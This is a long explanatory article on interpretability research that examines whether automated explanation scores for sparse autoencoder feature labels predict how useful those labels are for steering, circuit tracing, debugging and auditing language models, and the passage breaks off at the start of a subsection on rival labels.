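# Do high explanation scores predict whether feature labels are useful?

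## What is an explanation score, and what would it mean for it to predict usefulness?

An explanation score measures how well a short description of some part of a neural network predicts when that part is active. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, rely on these scores because language models now write millions of such descriptions, too many to check by hand. The score would predict usefulness if high-scoring descriptions also helped people change a model's behaviour, trace how it produced an answer, repair an error or find something hidden. Whether they do has to be tested separately.

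### Features, sparse autoencoders and labels

A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, the activations, and transforms that list layer by layer until it can predict the next token. Most of the individual units, or neurons, are hard to describe. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) explains that most neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they are active in contexts that can differ significantly. Researchers therefore look for directions in the activations (weighted combinations of neurons) that each correspond to one recognisable kind of input. A feature is a direction or unit of this sort, active on some inputs and not on others.

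The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that engineers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the standard form. For an activation vector $x$,

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}.$$

Each entry of the vector $z$ is one feature's activation on the token, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction of $x$, and the second penalises activity, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. The SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied had as many as 131,000 features, with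 fewer than 60 active at a time.

After training, these features have index numbers but no names. A label is a short natural-language description of a feature, usually written by a language model that has seen examples of text on which the feature is active. The practice goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 and to score the labels. OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or higher, and the vast majority scored poorly. SAE features score better than neurons on the same kind of test, which is one reason the procedure stayed in use despite the low early scores.

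### How a label gets its score

To label features, researchers first run the model and its SAE over a large body of text (10 million tokens for Paulo and colleagues) and record where and how strongly each feature activates.

A language model, the explainer, then writes the label. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues showed it 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens in brackets and their activation strengths listed underneath, and asked for a concise description of the common pattern. Their prompt includes an example in which three passages with the marked phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" are given a label about common idioms in text with positive sentiment. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

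Next, a judge model receives the label and new passages, but not the true activations, and predicts where the feature is active. The score measures how closely the predictions match the true activations. The same model can be both explainer and judge, though some researchers use separate models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, two models each wrote labels and tested the other's.

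Scores differ in what the judge has to predict. In simulation scoring, the original method of Bills and colleagues, the judge estimates the strength of the activation on every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between estimated and true values over all tokens pooled. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, spells out the formula, which in compact form is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,\hat{a})}{\mathrm{SD}(a)\,\mathrm{SD}(\hat{a})},$$

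where $a$ is the true activation on a token and $\hat{a}$ is the judge's estimate. To get the covariance on top, one takes each value's deviation from its own mean, multiplies the two deviations token by token, and averages the products over every token of every passage. Below the line stand the two standard deviations. A value of 1 means that the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the truth. Doubling every estimate leaves $r$ unchanged, so the judge needs the right pattern but not the right scale.

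Simulation is expensive. By the estimate of Paulo and colleagues it costs at least five times as much as the two simpler tests that they introduced, and about thirty times as much when the judge's provider does not disclose token probabilities for the prompt. Both of their tests treat the label as a classifier. In detection, the judge sees a whole passage without any marks and outputs 1 if it expects the feature to be active somewhere in it, 0 otherwise. In fuzzing, the passage comes with certain tokens marked, and the judge outputs 1 if the marked tokens are the ones that the label describes. The usual summary for either test is balanced accuracy:

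$$BA = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of positive items with a "yes"} + \text{share of negative items with a "no"}\right).$$

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. With equal numbers of positive and negative items, balanced accuracy equals the share of correct answers. Wang and colleagues define the score as this share in SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for SAEs.

Suppose a feature is active on words about taking a purchase back to the shop, and the explainer labels it "returning goods for a refund". The test set follows a 2024 write-up by EleutherAI, the research group behind the detection method. It has 50 passages on which the feature is active, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random passages on which it is inactive. The judge outputs "yes" for 41 of the 50 and "no" for 18 of the 20, so the detection score is (0.82 + 0.90)/2 = 0.86. A judge that output "yes"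 for every passage would be right on 50 of the 70, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5.

Suppose the same feature has a vaguer label, "shopping", and the judge correctly classifies 48 of the 50 active passages and 16 of the 20 random ones, for a score of 0.88. The vaguer label scores higher than "returning goods for a refund" because few random passages have anything to do with shops. The ranking would reverse if the random passages were replaced with 20 about shopping in which nobody returns anything. If the judge correctly rejected 17 of them under "returning goods for a refund" but only 3 under "shopping", the scores would be 0.835 and 0.555. A detection score therefore depends on the test set as well as the label. EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds harder ones, which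 are passages where the feature is silent but another feature with a similar direction is active.

In practice, scores fall within a fairly narrow range. When Paulo and colleagues assigned labels to features at random, the median score was 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing. Labels from their pipeline had median scores of about 0.75, and the middle half of the detection scores fell between 0.63 and 0.85. Chanin ran SAEBench's version of the score five times on one SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, and obtained a mean of 0.839. Two such averages must differ by about 0.016 to exceed noise from the random seed.

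The scoring methods also rank labels differently. Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, but only 0.44 between simulation and detection. One label in their set, which describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It is good enough for recognizing the right tokens once someone has marked them, but far too vague for picking out the passages that activate the feature. Human ratings of how well 81 labels fitted their passages correlated moderately with all three scores, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is reasonable support for the scores as measures of description, but the raters did not use the labels for a task.

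The way pipelines build fuzzing items can let a judge score well without using the label. Chen examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and labels, where most active passages are cropped so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the judge models. The rule's figure is uncertain because the site does not store the marks and Chen had to reconstruct them; it falls to 0.880 when the false marks are placed at random instead. The judge models rarely followed the shortcut in the few items that could reveal it. Even so, a fuzzing score is weak evidence about a label until it has been compared with such a rule's score on the same items. SAEBench shows its passages unmarked, so this shortcut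 cannot affect its scores.

### Usefulness as uplift

Researchers use SAE features to inspect a model's computation, to build explanations from several features and to manipulate behaviour, according to *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026). Four tasks cover most of these uses, and a label serves a different purpose in each.

Steering means changing a feature's activation while the model runs in order to change what it writes. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, the intervention adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations,

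$$x^{steer} = x + (\alpha\, m_f)\, v_f,$$

where $v_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $m_f$ is a scale such as the feature's maximum activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. (AxBench, the usual benchmark, rates the resulting text from 0 to 2.) The label's job is to help a person find the right feature: someone who wants a model to talk about cake searches the labels for cake.

In circuit tracing, an analyst works out which features influenced which others in producing one output, often using an attribution graph, whose nodes are features that the analyst interprets largely through their labels. In debugging, an engineer looks for the features behind an error in order to disable them. Chanin describes a benchmark built on this idea, in which a classifier learns from biased data where, for example, every doctor is male. The benchmark measures how much of the bias disappears when the features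 most closely associated with gender are removed. In manual debugging, labels help an engineer tell a feature for gender from a feature for medicine. In auditing, investigators look for undisclosed behaviour. In an auditing game, for example, they try to find a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into the model, and they use labels to search for relevant features.

A label is useful to the extent that people, or software agents, do such a task better with it than without it. This difference is the uplift. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, supply a formal version for explanations in general, which they call the behavioural value of an explanation:

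$$\Delta = B - B_{\neg\mathcal{E}},$$

where $B$ is the expected task performance of decision-makers who have the explanation and $B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$ is their expected performance without it. The difference can be negative. A plausible but wrong label may send an analyst after the wrong feature, and leave them worse off than if they had looked at the raw passages.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from an explanation computed entirely from inputs and predictions it already has. Such explanations help only because real users do not extract all the information in that material. Likewise, a ready-made label may provide close to zero uplift for an analyst who has time to read forty activating passages and write their own description, but the uplift could be large for someone who has to search a hundred thousand features in a few hours. Uplift therefore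 depends on the label, the task and the user, and any figure for it also depends on what the comparison group had to work with.

Guo and colleagues measured uplift in a small audit. They trained two models, one on data with toxic comments and one on data without, and asked a decision-maker to judge which kind of training a model had received. The decision-maker was Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for a person. Its accuracy rose by 0.00 when it saw the single most important SAE feature and by 0.04 when it saw the top five. These gains are small and come from a simulated user. They also reflect the whole display rather than the label alone, because the control condition had no information about features. To isolate the label's effect, the control group would need to see the same features and activating passages without the labels.

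Many measurements described as usefulness do not involve uplift. If an engineer amplifies a feature and the model begins to write about cake, it would have done so even if the feature's label were wrong or missing. Likewise, the debugging benchmark can rank SAEs by how well their features remove a bias without anyone reading a description. Such results are about the feature, and they are evidence about its label only if someone used the label to help choose the feature.

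### Three claims about prediction

"Explanation scores predict usefulness" can mean at least three things, each of which would justify a different decision.

| Level | Claim | Held fixed | Decision it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | SAEs with higher average scores are more useful | The model and, ideally, the labelling pipeline | Which SAE to train, publish or download |
| Feature | Within an SAE, features with higher-scoring labels are more useful | The SAE | Which features to examine first, and which to discard |
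| Label | Of two labels for one feature, the higher-scoring one helps more | The feature | Which label to display, and which explainer to use |

Wang and colleagues made a dictionary-level comparison. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, gave each SAE an average explanation score and an average steering score, and checked whether the two rankings agreed. Agreement would help someone choose between SAEs, but not between features within an SAE. Suppose one SAE averages 0.85 and another 0.75, and the first also steers better because its training went better overall. Within the first SAE, the features that steer best might still have the lowest explanation scores. Anyone who used individual scores to pick a feature would then be misled, even though the averages rank the two SAEs correctly.

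In practice, people rely most on the feature-level claim. Paulo and colleagues suggest that low scores make it easy to filter out bad labels, and a user who sorts features by score and reads only the first page is acting on the same idea. But a low score has two possible causes. Either the explainer wrote a poor label for a coherent feature, or the feature follows no pattern that a sentence could capture. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, make this objection to label-based scoring and propose a test that needs no label. The judge sees five passages, four that activate the feature and one intruder that does not, and has to pick out the intruder. People did so 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing. If a feature passes the intruder test but its label scores badly, the label is more likely to be at fault,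 and a better explainer might improve it. *FADE* (2025) also tries to separate the two causes, using four metrics instead of one, and warns that methods built on a single metric often yield incomplete or misleading descriptions.

Only the label-level comparison varies the label while holding the feature constant. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, their pipeline produced two labels for one feature. The explainer that saw only the strongest activations described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. The explainer that saw examples from the whole range of activations wrote a broader label, which covers buffers, zones and cushions as well as "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader label scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74, so the broader label better describes when the feature is active. An auditor who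 needs to know every context in which the feature might appear would presumably want that one. Someone who plans to amplify the feature strongly might be better served by the narrower label, which describes the passages where the feature is most active. The scores don't show which label is more useful for either task, because neither task was tested.

Human tests can have the same limit. For *SAEExplainer* (2026), annotators received anonymised labels from rival methods and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. This is a proper label-level comparison, with people in place of a judge model, but they were still predicting activations. The test can show that a label describes a feature well to humans, but not whether the label improves steering or auditing.

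The distinction between a feature and its label matters most when the feature is useful but the label is not. EleutherAI ran its pipeline on features that an earlier debugging study had implicated in a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies. One of them, in the fourth layer, was active on a dense scatter of function words and punctuation marks, and the explainer at first described it that way. But the tokens that the feature promotes in the output are "her", "she", "herself" and "hers". An engineer who wants to remove gender bias from the classifier would want to know about this feature, yet the label "function words and punctuation" would lead most people to skip it. Paulo and colleagues found something similar in a later layer of a Gemma model, where one feature leads the model to write words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs.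 Its detection score was 0.6, so a filter that kept only features with scores above 0.7 would have discarded it. They devised a further measure, intervention scoring, for labels that describe a feature's effects.

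## Why might a high score fail to carry over to a task?

There is a simple argument that a high score should carry over to prediction tasks. Suppose a shop's chatbot sometimes promises refunds that it should refuse, and an engineer wants to know which conversations lead it to do this. One feature inside the model is active on many of them, and its label is "customer threatens to complain". For each conversation, let $Y$ be 1 if the chatbot makes such a promise, $A$ be 1 if the feature is active, and $C$ be 1 if the label fits the conversation. The engineer works from the label, so the label helps to the extent that $C$ matches $Y$. An explanation score measures only how well $C$ matches $A$.

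### A guarantee for prediction tasks

The two are connected. If $C$ equals $A$ and $A$ equals $Y$, then $C$ must equal $Y$. So whenever $C$ and $Y$ differ, at least one of the two links has failed, and

$$P(C \neq Y) \le P(C \neq A) + P(A \neq Y).$$

If the feature agrees with the behaviour on 92% of conversations, and the label disagrees with the feature on 10%, then the label agrees with the behaviour on at least 100% − 8% − 10% = 82%. Agreement is this low only if the two kinds of error never fall on the same conversation. Errors that coincide cancel out, because each variable has only two values, so agreement could be as high as 98%. If the errors were independent, it would be about 84%.

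A better label lowers $P(C \neq A)$ and raises the guarantee by the same amount, which is the best reason to use the score as a proxy for usefulness. But 82% agreement may be of little use. If the chatbot makes bad promises in 5% of conversations, a rule that always predicts "no bad promise" is right in 95% of them. A guarantee based on comparing conversations that fit the label with those that don't would be more informative.

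Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, prove a result of this kind. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for properties of texts that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines attracts more clicks. It trains an SAE on text embeddings (lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text), selects the features that best predict the outcome, and asks a language model to label them. Each label then serves as a hypothesis about what drives the outcome. They measure how predictive a concept is by its separation score,

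$$S(C) = \left|E[Y \mid C=1] - E[Y \mid C=0]\right|,$$

which is the gap in average outcome between texts with and without the concept. $S(A)$ is the same gap for the feature. For any outcome between 0 and 1, the theorem states that

$$|S(C) - S(A)| \le \frac{1 - \min\{\text{precision},\ \text{recall}\}}{\min\{P(C=0),\ P(A=0)\}}.$$

Precision here is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label. The proof first compares these two groups of texts. Only the texts they don't share can make their average outcomes differ, by at most the larger of 1 − precision and 1 − recall. The same reasoning applies to the texts that don't fit the label and the texts that don't activate the feature, where the maximum difference is usually much smaller because these groups are large. Adding the two maximum differences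 gives the bound.

The theorem limits the loss of predictive power, whereas the simpler inequality limits the number of wrong predictions. Take a feature that is active on 5% of texts, with a label of precision 0.90 and recall 0.85. The theorem limits the loss to 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16. If the feature separates outcomes by 0.50, the label must separate them by at least 0.34. If the feature separates them by only 0.15, the label might not separate them at all. Weak separation is common in practice. For example, the 15 statistically significant hypotheses that HypotheSAEs found about headlines had separation scores between 0.09 and 0.26. In that range, the theorem guarantees little unless the label is very accurate.

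Experimental results are better than the worst case. Movva and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted star ratings in Yelp restaurant reviews and generated ten labels for each. They scored every label by F1, which combines precision and recall, on 100 reviews from the top tenth of the feature's positive activations and 100 from the bottom tenth. They kept the best and worst label for each feature, with median scores of 0.79 and 0.53, and had a language model check 10,000 new reviews against both sets. Together, the high-scoring labels explained 76% of the variance in star ratings, and the low-scoring ones explained 61%. For 17 of the 20 features, the higher-scoring label was also the better predictor by itself. For one feature, the label "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" (F1 of 0.79) explained 10% of the variance in ratings, while a vaguer label about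 the restaurant's attempts to respond to a problem explained almost none.

This experiment compared individual labels on an outcome other than the feature's own activity, and the score predicted usefulness. But the task was unusually close to the scoring test, because in both a language model reads a text and decides whether a description fits. The experiment also compared extremes, whereas in normal use HypotheSAEs generates three labels per feature and keeps the best. Skipping this selection made little difference on a dataset of congressional speeches. Without it, 14 of 20 hypotheses were significant instead of 15, and their combined predictive accuracy was the same.

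*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a 2025 position paper, treats hypothesis generation as particularly well suited to SAEs. It argues that many other methods can act on a concept the user already has in mind, but are less equipped to list concepts nobody has thought of. Good results in hypothesis generation may therefore not extend to steering or debugging. The guarantees also cover only predictions about inputs, and a label can describe what triggers a feature without describing what the feature does to the output.

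### Inputs that the score never covered

Every probability in the simple inequality refers to the same set of inputs. Explanation scores usually come from general web text, and the inputs in a task may be quite different. If no input is more than $k$ times as common in the task as in the scoring text, a label that disagrees with the feature on 10% of the scoring text can disagree on up to $k \times 10\%$ of the task's inputs, which is half of them when $k = 5$.

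Something like this could easily happen to the engineer with the chatbot. A label that confuses threats to complain with ordinary complaints will make few mistakes on web text, where most passages involve neither. In a shop's chat logs, the two are everywhere. (A change of language is another such shift.)

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores depend on the choice of text. They scored SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, on four collections: the Pile and C4, which are both general text, Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. For Pythia, the average detection score hardly moved, staying between 0.655 and 0.688. The scores of individual features changed a great deal. Even between the Pile and C4, the ten highest-scoring features overlapped less than they would by chance.

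Part of the change in scores between text collections may reflect real differences in how features behave, since a feature that specialises in one kind of text should score differently on another. Of the Pythia features, 258 activated at least once on the Pile, but only 215 did on Wikipedia. Specialisation is a less plausible explanation for the difference between two collections of general text, which van der Ben and colleagues attribute to sampling noise. In either case, a user who wants to rely on a feature's score should check it on text from the task.

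### Rare features

Features also usually appear more often in the scoring test than in ordinary text. In the largest SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied, the average feature is active on less than one token in 2,000. A random sample of passages would include almost no active ones, so scoring tests usually oversample them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), for instance, scored each label on 100 active and 100 inactive passages.

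Balanced samples are a sensible way to estimate two error rates: the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of active passages that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of inactive passages that it wrongly accepts. They can't tell a user how often the feature will be active on text that fits the label. That is the label's precision, and it depends on the share $p$ of passages on which the feature is active. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026), which deals with rare events in general, gives the formula:

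$$\text{Precision} = \frac{p \cdot TPR}{p \cdot TPR + (1-p) \cdot FPR}.$$

Suppose a label has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. Its balanced accuracy is 0.9, which is high by the standards of published labels. Suppose also that the feature is active on 1 passage in 1,000. In a million passages, the label fits 900 of the 1,000 where the feature is active and 99,900 of the 999,000 where it is inactive. The feature is therefore active on about 0.9% of the 100,800 passages that fit the label.

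Reducing false positives raises precision sharply, but the score barely changes:

| False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Precision on a balanced sample | Precision when 1 passage in 1,000 is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.900 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 0.945 | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.950 | 99.9% | 47% |

The last two labels differ by almost a factor of six in precision on real text, but by only 0.005 in balanced accuracy. A test with 100 inactive passages could not reliably tell them apart either, because the label with the 1% false-positive rate has about a 37% chance of producing no false positives.

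How much a low base rate matters depends on whether the user starts from the label or from an active feature. An auditor who uses a label to predict where a feature will be active needs high precision, so low base rates are a serious problem. An analyst tracing a circuit starts with a feature that is already active on the prompt and wants to know whether the label fits. The analyst therefore needs a high true-positive rate, which does not depend on how rare the feature is. But a vague label can easily have a high true-positive rate. "English text" is uninformative, yet it fits nearly every passage that activates a feature in an English corpus.

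Random inactive passages also rarely include texts that fit the label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts with the same meaning and character as a feature's activating examples, then checked whether the feature activated. Many interpretable features had poor sensitivity, meaning that they often stayed inactive, even though human raters confirmed that the new texts resembled the originals. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider, across seven SAE variants. The test needs no labels, so it measures a property of the feature, but it implies that even an accurate summary of the activating examples can suggest that a feature will activate on text where it doesn't.

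*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. A feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activates on "coffee" and "espresso", and in German and Japanese passages about coffee, but not on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". Someone who wrote a test prompt about crema and saw no activation might wrongly conclude that the model was not processing anything about coffee.

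### Similar features and missing features

A person who uses labels to find a feature starts with a concept and searches for a label that matches it. The scoring test checks one feature's label against text, so it doesn't show whether the label would fit other features equally well. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* points out that nothing in the method limits how similar two features may be, and that an SAE can end up with features that are each interpretable but aren't clearly distinct. Suppose five features all have labels about coffee with detection scores of 0.95, and only one of them is useful for the task. A user who relies on the scores has a one in five chance of choosing it. Testing the labels on counterexamples taken from similar features would show that some of them are too broad.

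Features that have little in common can also have similar labels. *SAEExplainer* checked for this in 2,000 features from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B by comparing how similar the features' directions were with how similar their labels were. Neuronpedia's labels tended to be broader, while the paper's method gave unrelated features more distinct labels. More distinct labels should make features easier to find, but the comparison did not include anyone searching for one.

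Sometimes the SAE has no feature for what the task requires, so $P(A \neq Y)$ in the inequality is large for every feature and no label can compensate. In the chatbot problem, one candidate might have a label that disagrees with its feature on only 2% of conversations, but a feature that disagrees with the behaviour on 45%. The inequality then guarantees that the label matches the behaviour on at least 53% of conversations. If a second candidate's label disagrees with its feature on 15%, but the feature disagrees with the behaviour on only 8%, the guarantee is 77%. An engineer who sorted the candidates by explanation score would choose the first, despite its lower guarantee.

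Which features an SAE learns depends partly on its random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. Features that appeared in more of the SAEs had higher detection scores on average, but a significant fraction of those that appeared in only one also scored well. An SAE can therefore miss an interpretable feature that another seed would have found, so the model may represent a concept even if no label mentions it.

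Movva and colleagues found that HypotheSAEs lost predictive power at different steps for different datasets. For headlines, the largest loss came from replacing the original embeddings with the SAE's features, before any labels were involved. This lowered the area under the curve (AUC) by 0.08. AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A larger SAE did not help. For restaurant reviews, most of the loss came from replacing the selected features with their labels, which lowered the share of explained variance by 6 percentage points. For congressional speeches, that step caused no loss. Better labels could have improved the predictions for reviews, but would not have reduced the main loss for headlines.

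### Noise in the score

Even when labels with higher true quality really are more useful, a study may find only a weak correlation, because it measures both quantities with error. Suppose an observed score is the sum of a stable true value and random noise. Its reliability $R$ is the share of its variance that comes from the true value:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{observed value})}.$$

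Noise that is unrelated to anything else leaves the covariance between score and usefulness unchanged, on average, but it increases both standard deviations, so the correlation shrinks:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{score}} \, R_{\text{usefulness}}}.$$

If the true correlation between score and usefulness is 0.6, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation would be $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.30} \approx 0.33$. The score would then appear to explain about 11% of the variance in usefulness instead of 36%.

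Actual reliabilities may be lower than 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues varied one part of the scoring pipeline at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features. Each cell below gives the value for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random sample of activating examples | 0.18 / 0.07 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
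| The text collection | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| The explainer model | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| The wording of the label | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Detection and simulation scores changed little when the label was paraphrased, which suggests that they depend on its meaning. They changed a great deal when the pipeline drew a new sample of examples from the same text. Reliability estimates that came out slightly negative are best read as zero. A user who took the top ten or twenty features by detection score would get a largely different list with another sample. The labels stayed similar in meaning across conditions even when their scores changed, so comparing the wording of two labels would not reveal that the scores are unstable.

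If the reliability of detection is 0.18, as it was for Pythia across samples, and the measure of usefulness has a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.6 would be observed as about 0.20. Averaging over $k$ independent samples raises reliability from $R$ to $kR/(1+(k-1)R)$, so ten samples would raise 0.18 to about 0.68, and the expected correlation to 0.38. These figures are rough because van der Ben and colleagues used one judge model, one layer of each language model and at most 267 features per condition.

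This kind of noise affects comparisons between whole SAEs less, because averaging over hundreds of features reduces it. These comparisons can still be skewed if the SAEs went through different pipelines. The type of SAE explained at most 11% of the variance in scores. That maximum was for detection on Apertus, where the choice of text collection explained 50%.

Scores can also mislead when a rule can answer test items without the label. Such shortcuts would not change the correlation between scores and usefulness if they raised every score equally, but they can weaken it if they help some features more than others. Chen used one judge to score 49 GPT-2 features twice, on Neuronpedia's cropped passages and on longer passages cut at random positions. The mean simulation score was 0.48 on the cropped passages and 0.33 on the longer ones, though the passages differed in both length and their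 mix of active and inactive examples. The two rankings of features correlated at 0.73, and the study did not show that cropping had reordered them. Scores were less dependable for choosing between rival labels for one feature. The top-scoring label differed between two halves of the same test set for 25% to 31% of features.

A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.33 needs to know how reliable the explanation score and the usefulness measure are before concluding that the link is weak. Someone choosing features from a single published score needs to account only for the noise in that score, because error in a study's measure of usefulness does not affect how useful the chosen features turn out to be. If the correlation without measurement error is 0.6 and the score's reliability is 0.5, the correlation that applies to their choice is $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.42$.

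## Does a label that predicts when a feature is active also say what the feature does?

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. The feature is active where "war" could plausibly come next, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", and it makes that word more likely.

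A feature might activate on passages about competition in business but make the model write about war when amplified. The label "competition in business" could then get a high detection score, yet it would mislead someone who amplified the feature to get text about business. The label "war" would prevent that mistake, but it might get a low detection score because the feature may not activate on ordinary passages about armies and battles.

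### Why triggers and effects differ

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats an SAE feature as a pair of learned directions. The encoder direction (from $W_{enc}$) determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction (from $W_{dec}$) determines what it contributes when it is. Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores depend only on when and how strongly the feature is active. Replacing the decoder direction with a random one would therefore leave these scores unchanged, even though amplifying the feature would have a different effect.

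Real SAEs are less extreme, because they are trained to reconstruct the model's activations from these directions. In the Gemma 2 SAEs, for example, the two directions are closely aligned. Triggers and effects can still differ, because a model's activations carry information about the next token as well as about the text so far. Paulo and colleagues explain their "reputation" feature this way, as one that is active in contexts where the likely next words relate to reputation. Describing those contexts would require an explainer to work out roughly how the model arrives at its prediction, while describing the effect only requires identifying which words become more likely.

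How a feature's input and output sides compare also depends on the layer. Liu and Deng compared each feature's encoder direction with the model's input vocabulary to find the tokens that would activate it, and its decoder direction with the output vocabulary to find the tokens it promotes. They then counted the features whose tokens formed a coherent cluster, such as "freezer", "frozen" and "cold". In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many features had a coherent cluster of input tokens, but almost none had a coherent cluster of output tokens. After the first third of the model, hardly any features had a coherent input cluster, and by the final layer more than half had a coherent output cluster. Gemma 2 models showed no such split, probably because they use the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them.

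Liu and Deng tested whether a feature's weights predict its effect on the output. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they took 100 features per layer that promoted a coherent cluster of tokens, set each to zero on the prompt that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit (the model's raw score) of the feature's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of matching size that were active at the same position. The weights can therefore be used to predict the effect, at least for features of this kind. Only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models met Liu and Deng's thresholds for inclusion. Some of the others may affect attention, by changing which earlier tokens the current token attends to or how much later tokens attend to it. A list of activating passages or promoted tokens would not reveal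 such a role.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues devised intervention scoring to test labels that describe a feature's effects. For each feature, they collected 40 passages that activate it, each 64 tokens long, and cut each passage off at the first active token. They used 10 of these to write the label and kept 30 for scoring.

To write the label, they amplified the feature at the end of each of the ten passages and showed an explainer the tokens whose probability rose most. In one example from their prompt, the passage is "Given 4x is less than 10," the tokens are "4", "10", "40" and "2", and the label is "numbers". They did not show the explainer where else the feature is active.

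For the score, the model continued each of the other thirty passages by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A second language model then read each continuation, followed by the statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. Paulo and colleagues recorded how probable this model found the label as the end of that statement. Writing $\ell$ for the label, the score is

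$$S = E[\log p(\ell \mid \text{text with the feature amplified})] - E[\log p(\ell \mid \text{normal text})].$$

If the label "numbers" has an average log-probability of −6.0 after normal text and −4.5 after amplified text, its score is 1.5, meaning amplification makes the label about 4.5 times as likely. Subtracting the log-probability after normal text keeps a label from scoring well just because it is plausible after any text.

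A strong enough intervention could still inflate the score by making the model repeat the same few tokens, which any explainer can describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the intervention's strength for each feature until the model's next-token probabilities had changed by a set amount, and compared scores only when that amount was the same. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

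They also ran two controls on an SAE from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Shuffling the labels among the features lowered the scores, so the labels carried information about their own features. Labels for an SAE with random weights also scored lower, so the explainer could not find a describable effect for any arbitrary direction. Scores were higher in later layers, which are closer to the output.

Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between intervention scores and fuzzing scores for the same features in layer 32. They concluded that some features get low fuzzing scores because their effects are easier to describe than their triggers. But the fuzzing score tested a label written from activating passages, while the intervention score tested a separate label written from effects. The result therefore does not show that labels with high fuzzing scores are bad at predicting effects.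 The correlation was close to zero in early layers, where intervention scores were small for all features, and in layer 41.

### Rival labels for the same feature

To find out whether a label that describes a feature's triggers well also describes its effects, we have to test the same label on both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this for several labels per feature.

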